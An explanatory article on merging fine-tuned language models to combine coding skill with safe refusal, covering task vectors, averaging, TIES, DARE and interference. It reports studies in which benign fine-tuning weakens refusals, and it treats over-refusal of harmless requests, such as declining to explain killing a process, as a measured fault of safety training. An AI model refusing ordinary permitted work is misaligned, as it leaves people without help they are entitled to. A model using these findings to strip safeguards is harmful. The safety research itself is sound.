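# Merging specialised fine-tuned language models to combine coding skill with safe refusal

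## Why developers combine fine-tuned variants of one model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers by which the network multiplies the signals passing through it. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller collection of example requests and answers. A company might fine-tune one copy of a model on programming exercises and another on examples of declining dangerous requests, and then want a single system that does both.

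### Fine-tuning, adapters and refusal

Fine-tuning starts from weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that makes the example answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ the developer's standing instructions and $a_i$ the answer the model should learn to give. The sum runs over the examples and nothing else. If no example concerns a dangerous request, training can change how the model handles dangerous requests without any penalty.

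Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the model computes with W + BA, where BA is scaled by a fixed factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to W permanently. The developer can also ship the adapter as a separate file.

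Safety training is largely fine-tuning too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how developers train the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that human raters preferred. The resulting aligned model follows ordinary instructions but declines harmful ones. In Kim and Kim's examples from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a well-aligned model should refuse "How do I shoot someone?" and answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" As an alternative to flat refusal, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training a model to help as far as a safety policy allows, which shifts attention from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer.

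### Why teams train specialists separately

A specialist is a variant fine-tuned for one skill or behaviour, and the starting model is the saved copy of the weights from which all the specialists are fine-tuned. Developers train specialists separately partly for organisational reasons. A coding team and a safety team can each choose their own data, training settings and stopping point, and either can redo its part without rerunning the other's.

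Data are often the harder constraint. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that companies rarely release the examples they used to align their models. An outside developer who wants to train for safety and code together therefore has to use substitutes, typically text generated by another model. Merging requires the finished weights but not the data used to train them. It also needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. Song and Zheng (2026) present these savings as the main attraction of merging in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

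Developers can also reuse separate specialists. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built safety specialists from 100 to 2,500 public examples and kept the least harmful one. Because that specialist is not tied to any task, a developer can train it once and apply it to models for different tasks, such as mathematics or medicine.

Developers can also use models that other people have already trained. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, tagged as derivatives of just four small starting models. An organisation that downloads one of these often has neither the original training recipe nor the budget to repeat the safety training.

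### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers combine fine-tuned variants mainly because fine-tuning an aligned model for code often weakens its refusals. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. In most of the experiments below, the "attack" is a plain request with no trick in it. Another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

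Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. After training on Alpaca, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on Dolly, it rose somewhat less, from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless.

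Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in newer models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models with five random seeds each, and harmfulness rose in every case. When they kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the new content causes most of the increase and the mechanics of training cause little of it. They also found that the same model, data and settings gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, so differences of a few points between studies mean very little.

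In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for code. They used LoRA to fine-tune four aligned models on harmless data and measured the average refusal rate over seven tests, where higher is mostly safer. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than the originals. Code training lowered the refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B (from 78.1% to 13.6%), 29.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 22.9 for Gemma-3-4B and only 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. Each figure comes from a single run, but seed noise of the size Fraser and colleagues saw can't explain the difference between 64.5 and 0.3. A developer therefore can't predict the loss from the type of data and has to measure it on the model at hand, preferably with several tests, since one medical fine-tune refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

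The effect of mathematics training on safety depends heavily on how the training is done. Seth and colleagues found safety losses of at most 5.6 points, while Djuhera and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers on one test rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is one plausible cause of the difference. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised it tenfold and found that accuracy improved on most tasks but the safety loss grew in all three of their models. A developer who tunes only for the skill will therefore tend to choose the setting that does more damage to safety.

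Most other results also show fine-tuning weakening safety, though by varying amounts. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful-answer rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 customer messages about bookings cut the share of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. Models in circulation seem to lose less safety on average. Han and Takahashi tested eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than the official aligned version, or about 3.1 points lower if the plain pretrained model is excluded from the eight. One of the eight was 6.2 points safer, and a second group, from Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average drop. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some models built to be unsafe, so these averages are weak evidence about the typical downloaded model.

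According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026), refusals weaken more when the fine-tuning data resemble the original safety training data. A developer without access to the safety data cannot check for this resemblance, which may partly explain why the effect of fine-tuning on refusals is hard to predict.

### Over-refusal and the trade-off curve

The obvious remedy is to train harder on refusals, but this can make the model refuse harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) treats it as a frequent by-product of safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that the model learns to react to phrases from the harmful training examples, including phrases that are innocent in themselves. A coding assistant with this fault might refuse to explain how to kill a process. When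 Zhang and colleagues mixed safety examples into mathematics training, settings that lowered the attack success rate generally raised over-refusal.

It would be wrong to conclude that every safe model must be a prudish one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both faults in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Five of their models, on a test called OR-Bench:

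| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen beats Llama and Airavata on both counts. Among the first three models, any improvement on one count comes with a loss on the other. Such a set of models forms a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Adding refusal data to one model tends to move it along a curve. Better training data or methods can move the whole curve, which would explain why the correlation across models from different makers is close to zero.

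The same trade-off curve can be drawn for coding skill and safety. The standard measure of coding skill is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which the model's first answer passes the tests. Suppose model A has a pass@1 of 70% and an attack success rate of 20%, while model B has 60% and 5%. Neither is better on both measures, so both sit on the curve. A merge that scored 65% and 12.5% would only match the average of the two. Nearly everyone would prefer a merge that scored 69% and 6% to model A, even though A codes slightly better. Any such comparison also needs to measure over-refusal separately, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%.

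### Task vectors and the four routes

Most merging methods work with the change that fine-tuning made and not with the finished weights as such. A specialist's task vector is its weights minus the starting model's weights, taken entry by entry:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

If a weight was 0.50 in the starting model and is 0.58 in the coding specialist, the matching entry of the coding task vector is 0.08. For a matrix that LoRA has adapted, the task vector is the adapter's product BA multiplied by its scaling factor. Seth and colleagues obtain a safety task vector in the same way, by training a model further on human preferences and subtracting the weights it had before that training.

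The subtraction requires a shared architecture because every entry needs a counterpart. It also requires a shared starting model because the units inside a network layer have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights 1 and −1, and a second network computes the same thing with the two units swapped, so its weights are −1 and 1. The average is 0 and 0, so the averaged layer's output no longer depends on its input. The difference between the two is just as useless, since it reflects only the ordering of the units and nothing either network has learned. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from one starting model avoids this because each unit largely keeps the role it acquired in pretraining. It also tends to keep the specialists close together in weight space, which helps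 because the possible harm from averaging two models grows with the square of the distance between them.

A task vector holds everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or not. When a developer makes a coding specialist from an aligned model and it loses half its refusals on the way, the coding task vector contains the new skill and the damage together, with no label on either. Developers have four broad ways of dealing with this:

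- They can merge all the weights, by averaging the specialists or adding their task vectors to the starting model.
- They can merge only selected weights, for instance just the layers where fine-tuning seems to have disturbed safety.
- They can keep the specialists separate and either send each request to the most suitable one (routing) or pass it through several in turn (chaining).
- They can train one model after all, on a mixture of coding and safety data or on the specialists' own outputs.

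## How weights are averaged, added and trimmed

Standard full-weight merging methods use arithmetic to combine the weights of several specialised fine-tuned models into one model of the same size. Most of them date from 2022 to 2024, and they still take up a large part of Song and Zheng's 2026 survey.

A small example can run through all of them. Suppose a model has only four weights. One developer fine-tunes it for code and another for refusal, which gives two task vectors:

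$$\tau_{\text{code}} = (0.4,\ -0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.0) \qquad \tau_{\text{refusal}} = (-0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.5)$$

Coding training and refusal training moved entries 1 and 2 in opposite directions and entry 3 in the same direction. Only refusal training moved entry 4. Real changes are far smaller. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002.

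### Why averaging can work at all

The average of two working neural networks is not guaranteed to work. The usual explanation for why it sometimes does involves the loss, the number that training reduces. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible setting of the weights. If two models lie in the same low region, and the ground stays low along the straight line between them, every model on that line is also good, including their average.

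Song and Zheng give the formal version. The points on the line are $\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$, with α running from 0 to 1, and the loss barrier is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \max_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta(\alpha)) - \max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1), \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)$$

If the two ends have losses of 0.8 and 0.9 and the worst point between them has a loss of 1.4, the barrier is 0.5, and a merge near that point will be much worse than either model. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers say the models have linear mode connectivity.

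In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) mapped such a region for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it twice on ImageNet, a photo-classification task, and computed the error across the plane containing the starting model and both results. The error formed a basin, with its lowest point between the models. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP 50 times, changing only the random seed. A single run classified 79.72% of the images correctly, while the model made by averaging the weights of all 50 runs classified 80.59% correctly. The runs all lay at almost exactly the same distance from that average, so averaging even a few of them moves the weights closer to the centre, where the model performs better.

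Those experiments involve one task and therefore one loss landscape. Merging a code specialist with a refusal specialist involves two, and the merged model needs low loss in both. Song and Zheng's bound on the harm from averaging doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the merged model's loss on a task with the average of its two sources' losses on that task. The refusal specialist may code badly, so even with no barrier, the merged model's programming loss could be halfway between those of the two specialists.

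The evidence that low regions for different tasks overlap is mostly empirical. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) merged pairs of image-classification specialists, and the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The researchers also found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, which they suspect limits interference, where one specialist's weight changes cause the loss of another's skill. A common measure of how closely two vectors align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite directions. The example's vectors have a cosine of about −0.56, so they conflict more than most real pairs seem to.

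Averaging fails when a region of high loss lies between the models' weights. Wortsman and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which two networks started from the same random weights and trained on ImageNet with the data in different orders. The averaged network did no better than guessing. Averaging worked when the two runs shared the first part of their training before splitting. Specialists fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also share their early training, which is why a common starting model matters so much.

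Models fine-tuned from the same base don't always merge well, though. Wortsman and colleagues saw barriers between such models, mainly at high learning rates. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate hurt merged models sooner than it hurt the individual specialists. A coding team that raises the learning rate for a slightly better pass@1 may therefore lose that gain in the merge, on top of the safety loss that *DataRx* measured. Song and Zheng add that merging can also fail when the models' training procedures are very different or when there are many unrelated tasks.

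### Soups and straight lines

Uniform averaging adds N models weight by weight and divides by N:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

Wortsman and colleagues call the result a model soup. In the example, it equals the starting model plus half of each task vector, or (−0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.25). Code training had raised weight 1, but in the merged model it is slightly below its starting value. Weight 4 gets only half of the refusal change, even though code training did not change it.

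Averaging has no coefficient to set, so the user chooses only which models to include. Wortsman and colleagues designed these averages, called soups, for many runs on the same task with different training settings, where the usual practice is to keep only the best run. Their greedy soup sorts the runs by accuracy on held-out examples, starts with the best, and adds each further run only if the averaged model's accuracy doesn't fall. It kept five of 72 CLIP runs and scored 81.03%, against 80.38% for the best single run and 79.97% for the uniform soup of all 72.

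A greedy soup of specialists would be more awkward, because the procedure uses a single score to choose which models to keep. A developer would first have to combine pass@1, attack success rate and over-refusal into one number. If the score were pass@1 alone, the procedure would reject a refusal specialist that lowered it by even a fraction of a point.

Linear interpolation lets the user favour one of two models:

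$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{code}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{refusal}}$$

At α = 0.25 the change from the starting model is (0.15, −0.025, 0.25, 0.125), and at α = 0.75 it is (−0.35, 0.125, 0.15, 0.375). Entry 1 changes sign at α = 0.4. Because the two coefficients add up to 1, the user can calculate the merge without a copy of the starting model. It also means that increasing one specialist's share always reduces the other's, even for weights on which they don't conflict.

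### Adding task vectors

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, removes that constraint. It multiplies each task vector by a merge coefficient λ and adds the results to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \lambda_{\text{code}}\,\tau_{\text{code}} + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,\tau_{\text{refusal}}$$

Setting both coefficients to 0.5 gives the uniform average again, while setting both to 1 gives a change of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Weight 4 then receives the whole refusal change. Weight 3 moves by 0.4, further than either specialist moved it, because the two changes add up. With many specialists, such overshoots can move the model out of the low-loss region, so users often set λ well below 1.

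Ilharco and colleagues mostly used a single λ for the whole sum and chose it by testing on held-out data. For users without such data, *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends λ = 0.4, which produces (−0.08, 0.04, 0.16, 0.2) in the example.

A coefficient can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. This was an early sign that weight arithmetic could affect safety-related behaviour as well as accuracy.

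### Spherical interpolation

Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. In the example, the code vector has length 0.51 and the refusal vector 0.81, but their average has length 0.34. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which comes from computer animation, follows an arc between two vectors in place of the straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\theta_1 \sin(\Omega - \alpha\Omega) + \theta_2 \sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

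Here Ω is the angle between the two vectors. If they have equal lengths, every interpolated vector has that length too; otherwise the length varies, but it shrinks less than under plain averaging.

The angle Ω between the two task vectors is about 124 degrees, so SLERP at the midpoint multiplies each vector by 1.06. The result is (−0.21, 0.11, 0.42, 0.53), with a length of 0.72. This is nearly the same as the result of task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1.

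However, Song and Zheng's formula uses the models' whole weights, for which SLERP usually differs much less from a plain average. Fine-tuning changes are small relative to the weights themselves, so the weights of two specialists fine-tuned from the same model should point in almost the same direction. At an angle of 10 degrees, SLERP's midpoint coefficients are 0.502 each, against 0.5 for the plain average. This may explain why linear and spherical merges of a medical model and a chat model scored within half a point of each other in *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024).

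The user chooses α. Song and Zheng report that most people apply SLERP to each layer separately, because a single angle for the whole network hides differences between layers. In *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models*, Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues (2025) point out that SLERP's main limitation is that it can merge only two models at a time.

### TIES: trimming and choosing a sign

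Yadav and colleagues blame two faults of averaging for much of the damage it does. A change that matters to one specialist gets diluted by small, unimportant changes in the others, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries that are largest in absolute value and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total: $\gamma = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_i \hat\tau_i\right)$.
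3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

The last step multiplies the merged vector by λ and adds the result to the starting model. In this published form, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) also uses, λ scales every specialist's contribution by the same factor, so it can't give refusal more weight than code.

With k at 50%, trimming leaves (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0) of the code vector and (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.5) of the refusal vector. The totals are −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the elected sign is negative for entry 1 and positive for entries 3 and 4. The merged vector before scaling is

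$$(-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$$

Entries 3 and 4 keep their full size because the average ignores zeros. With zeros included, they would be 0.15 and 0.25. In entry 1, the refusal change takes effect in full and the code change is dropped. The result at such an entry can switch abruptly. If code training had moved weight 1 by 0.61 instead of 0.4, the merged value would be +0.61 instead of −0.6. The rule favours larger changes, and a specialist may have large changes simply because its developer trained it for longer.

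Yadav and colleagues trimmed task vectors because keeping only the largest 20% of entries hardly lowered a specialist's score on its own task. They added the sign vote because flipping the signs of those large entries steadily ruined the score, while flipping the other 80% made little difference. Their default for users without tuning data is therefore to keep the top 20% and set λ to 1.

A small k is also risky. If the example keeps only the largest quarter of each vector, all that remains is the code vector's 0.4 and the refusal vector's −0.6, both in entry 1. The merged vector is then (−0.6, 0, 0, 0), which contains nothing from the coding specialist. Real vectors have billions of entries and won't lose one specialist's changes entirely, but the specialist with the larger changes still tends to determine the result wherever the two disagree.

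The sign vote in TIES has no effect when there is only one task vector. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) merged a language model into a model that also handles images using a single task vector, so TIES only trimmed the vector and added it. The same happens when a developer adds one trimmed coding vector to an aligned starting model. The sign vote then does not protect refusals, because the refusal training is in the starting model and has no vector of its own.

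### DARE: random dropping

DARE (short for "drop and rescale") also thins out the task vectors, but it does so at random. It sets each entry to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here m is a list of random ones and zeros, with a one wherever the method drops an entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. With p at one half, the method doubles the surviving entries. One possible draw keeps entries 1 and 2 of the code vector and entries 2 and 4 of the refusal vector:

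| | Before | After dropping | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.0) | (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.2, 0, 0) |
| Refusal | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | (0, 0.2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0.4, 0, 1.0) |

DARE doesn't combine the vectors, so the user has to pair it with a method that does. Adding half of each vector gives (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5). In this draw, entry 1 follows the code change, the refusal change in entry 4 keeps its original size, and entry 3 becomes zero although both specialists raised it. TIES with k at 50% would give (0.8, 0.4, 0, 1.0) from the same draw, so entry 1 has the opposite sign from the result of TIES alone, and another draw could reverse it again.

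The rescaling preserves each entry's expected value, because an entry is kept with probability 1 − p and, if kept, multiplied by 1/(1 − p). Yu and colleagues use this to show that the expected output of a layer also stays the same. Averaged over all possible draws, the DARE merge in the example equals the plain average, (−0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.25).

Raising the drop rate p reduces how often two specialists both change the same weight. At p = 0.5, both specialists' changes survive at 25% of the weights. At p = 0.9, both survive at 1% of the weights, exactly one survives at 18%, and the other 81% keep their starting values.

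The price is random error. If a layer's inputs are $x_j$ and the changes to the matching weights are $\delta_j$, one draw shifts the layer's output away from its expected value with a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_j^2\,\delta_j^2$$

The leading factor rises from 9 at a drop rate of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99. With thousands of tiny changes, the errors are small next to the output and largely cancel out. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes in several specialised models with little loss of performance. At 99%, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still did well, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion failed.

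The method breaks down when the weight changes are large, as Yu and colleagues showed with the coding model WizardCoder-Python-13B. Its developers fine-tuned it from Code Llama, which was made by training the general model Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. WizardCoder's weights mostly differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues measured the changes from Llama 2 and dropped only 10% of them, pass@1 on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 63.41% to zero. If a coding model descended from Code Llama is merged with a refusal model descended from Llama 2, their nearest shared ancestor is Llama 2, so the coding vector will contain these large changes.

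Rescaling also makes sense only when changes are dropped at random. When Yu and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of the changes in a 7-billion-weight mathematics model and rescaled the rest, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 46.70% to 0.37%. The remaining changes were already the largest, so multiplying them altered the weights far too much.

### Model Stock: letting the angle decide

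Model Stock tries to spare the user the choice of a coefficient. Jang and colleagues start from the thin shell around the average of many runs and ask how to get close to its centre with only two runs. Their answer is to average the two and then pull the result back towards the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\cdot\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{start}}, \qquad t = \frac{2\cos\phi}{1+\cos\phi}$$

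The method measures φ, the angle between the two task vectors, separately in each layer. For N runs, the ratio becomes $t = N\cos\phi / (1 + (N-1)\cos\phi)$.

The formula follows from treating each task vector as a shared part of length m plus noise of length s. Assume, as Jang and colleagues observed for CLIP, that the noise in each run is perpendicular to both the shared part and the other run's noise. Then $\cos\phi = m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, which is the shared part's fraction of each task vector's squared length. Averaging the two vectors halves the squared length of the noise, so the best estimate of the shared part is the average multiplied by $m^2/(m^2+s^2/2)$. Written in terms of $\cos\phi$, this factor is t. It is near 1 when the task vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the merge keeps almost all of the average. As they approach perpendicular, t falls towards 0 and the merge moves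 back towards the starting model.

This is sensible for two runs on one task, because whatever they don't share is probably an accident of training. But for a code specialist and a refusal specialist, what they don't share includes their skills. If their task vectors are perpendicular, t = 0 and Model Stock would return the starting model. At a cosine of 0.1, it would keep only 18% of the average. In the example, t is about −2.5, and the merged change is (0.25, −0.12, −0.50, −0.62), which points away from the average of the two vectors. The method has no setting to correct this, so it's a poor fit for combining different skills.

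### What MergeKit automates

Few developers program these methods themselves. MergeKit, an open-source library from the company Arcee, runs them from a short text file that names the models, the method and its settings. A setting can be one number for the whole model, differ by component, or vary gradually from layer to layer. Goddard and colleagues designed the library to load only the weights it needs for each operation, so it can merge large models on a laptop without a graphics processor. People can share and rerun these text files, and a web version uploads the finished model to Hugging Face. By 2024, people had used MergeKit to make thousands of merged models.

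The arithmetic is therefore nearly free, and the user's work lies in filling in the settings and testing what comes out:

| Method | Needs the starting model's weights | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | No | Which models to include |
| Greedy soup | No | The score that decides which models stay |
| Linear interpolation | No | α |
| Task arithmetic | Yes | λ, either shared or one per specialist |
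| SLERP | No | α, often one per layer |
| TIES | Yes | The share of entries to keep, and λ |
| DARE | Yes | The drop rate, and a second method with its own settings |
| Model Stock | Yes | Which models to include |

### Coefficients and the trade-off curve

In linear interpolation, the merged model is the code specialist at α = 0 and the refusal specialist at α = 1, so its coding and safety scores match theirs at those values. In between, the scores need not change linearly, even though the weights do. At α = 0.5, the merge might nearly match the better specialist on each measure, or it might be worse than both specialists on both. A developer has to build and test several merges to find the trade-off curve for a given pair of specialists and merging method, and then choose a coefficient from that curve.

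In task arithmetic, the developer sets two coefficients, one for each skill. Their ratio sets the balance between the skills, and their overall size sets how far the merged model moves from the starting model. Both the ratio and the size are worth varying, because a merge can fail if the balance is wrong or the total change is too large.

Equal coefficients rarely give the specialists equal influence. One way to see this is to measure how far the merged model moves along each task vector, as a percentage of that vector's full length:

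| λ for code | λ for refusal | Movement along the code vector | Movement along the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | −35% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 53% | −1% |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −41% | 66% |
| 0 | 1 | −88% | 100% |

A negative figure means the merged model has moved in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning change. With equal coefficients, the merge keeps a third of the refusal change and almost none of the code change, because the refusal vector is longer and the two vectors partly oppose each other. Keeping an equal share of both changes requires coefficients of about 0.58 for code and 0.42 for refusal. If the vectors were perpendicular, they would not oppose each other, but the longer one would still move the weights further.

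Even when two vectors move the weights equally far, one can influence behaviour more than the other. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues note that a change to a weight affects a layer's output in proportion to the signal that the weight multiplies. Suppose weight 3 receives a signal of 10 and the other three weights receive 0.1. The code vector then shifts the output by about 3 and the refusal vector by about 1, although the refusal vector is longer. Their method measures typical signals on a sample of general text and shrinks the merged change where the signals are strong. A factor ω controls the amount of shrinking. At ω = 0.4, the weights with the strongest signals keep 40% of their change, and at ω = 1 nothing shrinks.

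Another option is to learn the coefficients. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging*, give each specialist one coefficient per layer. They adjust these until the merged model's internal signals and output probabilities resemble the code specialist's on coding requests, the mathematics specialist's on mathematics problems, and so on. The procedure needs only five to ten example requests per skill, without answers. It minimises

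$$\sum_k \beta_k\left(\mathcal{L}^{(k)}_{\text{hidden}} + \mathcal{L}^{(k)}_{\text{output}}\right)$$

plus a penalty that keeps the coefficients near their initial values. The two losses measure the mismatch with specialist k, and the user sets the weight $\beta_k$ according to how much that skill matters. They tested the method on chat, mathematics and code specialists but not on a refusal specialist. For refusal, the example requests would presumably have to be harmful ones, and a handful of them would cover very few of the ways in which people ask for dangerous help.

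The data used to pick the coefficients can't also provide a fair test of the merged model. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues kept to recommended and default settings because searching for the best values on each benchmark would have fitted the merge to the benchmark. The same applies to refusals. If a developer tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts, the rate will probably be higher on new prompts. A sound comparison needs separate prompts for the final measurement, including harmless ones to detect over-refusal.

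## Why merged skills interfere with each other

Merging a good coding specialist with a good refusal specialist can produce a model that does one of the two jobs badly. Researchers have proposed four main causes. Fine-tuning may have changed the same weights in opposite directions in the two specialists, or changed one specialist's weights far more than the other's. Both task vectors may contain the same general changes to how the model follows instructions, which the merge then adds twice. Finally, the merge may move the model too far from its starting weights. Each cause would need a different remedy, so it matters which ones the evidence supports.

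### Opposite signs

The best-known explanation for interference is that fine-tuning changes the same parameter in opposite directions in different specialists, which TIES addresses with a sign vote. If these sign conflicts caused most interference, pairs of specialists with more conflicts should merge worse.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested this with eight specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B, each for a different language task. They merged all 28 possible pairs with five methods. For each pair they computed the share of weights with conflicting signs, the cosine between the task vectors, and two measures of how far the individual changes differed. None of these measures had a statistically significant correlation with the loss of accuracy under any method. With 28 pairs, a correlation has to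 exceed about 0.37 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a weaker one. One likely reason for the result is that most task vectors are nearly perpendicular. If their entries are otherwise unrelated, about half the signs will conflict whatever the two tasks are, so the share of conflicting signs varies too little between pairs to predict much.

The distance between the specialists' hidden states, the internal signals a model computes while reading a text, predicted the loss better. Cao and colleagues gave the specialists the same inputs and compared their signals in the last layer. This distance correlated significantly with the loss under every merging method except DARE. If two specialists' signals are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's signal must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so its squared error relative to that specialist is at least Δ²/4. However, a merged model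 can sometimes give the right answer without reproducing a specialist's internal signals.

The choice of tasks also mattered far more than the choice of method. In about two-thirds of 25 random groups of eight specialists built on another model, Mistral-7B, at least one specialist lost over 30% of its score. In one group, replacing the task whose hidden states differed most from the others reduced the worst loss from 70.8% to 17.8%. These were mostly short language tasks, so the result may not hold for code and refusals. However, a developer can measure hidden states before merging with little compute.

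### Unequal size

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, directly tested the effect of task-vector length. They fine-tuned CLIP for eight image-classification tasks, then retrained one specialist at ten times the learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. They did this for each task in turn. On average, the merged model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES.

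They explain the loss with a short calculation. Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer. Their sum then has these cosines with the two originals:

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{long}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \qquad \cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{short}}) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

If two vectors are perpendicular and one is five times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer vector and 0.20 with the shorter one, so the merged change points almost entirely in the longer vector's direction. The smaller skill doesn't necessarily disappear, because the sum still contains all of the shorter vector. The skill suffers because the longer vector also changes how the model handles that skill's inputs.

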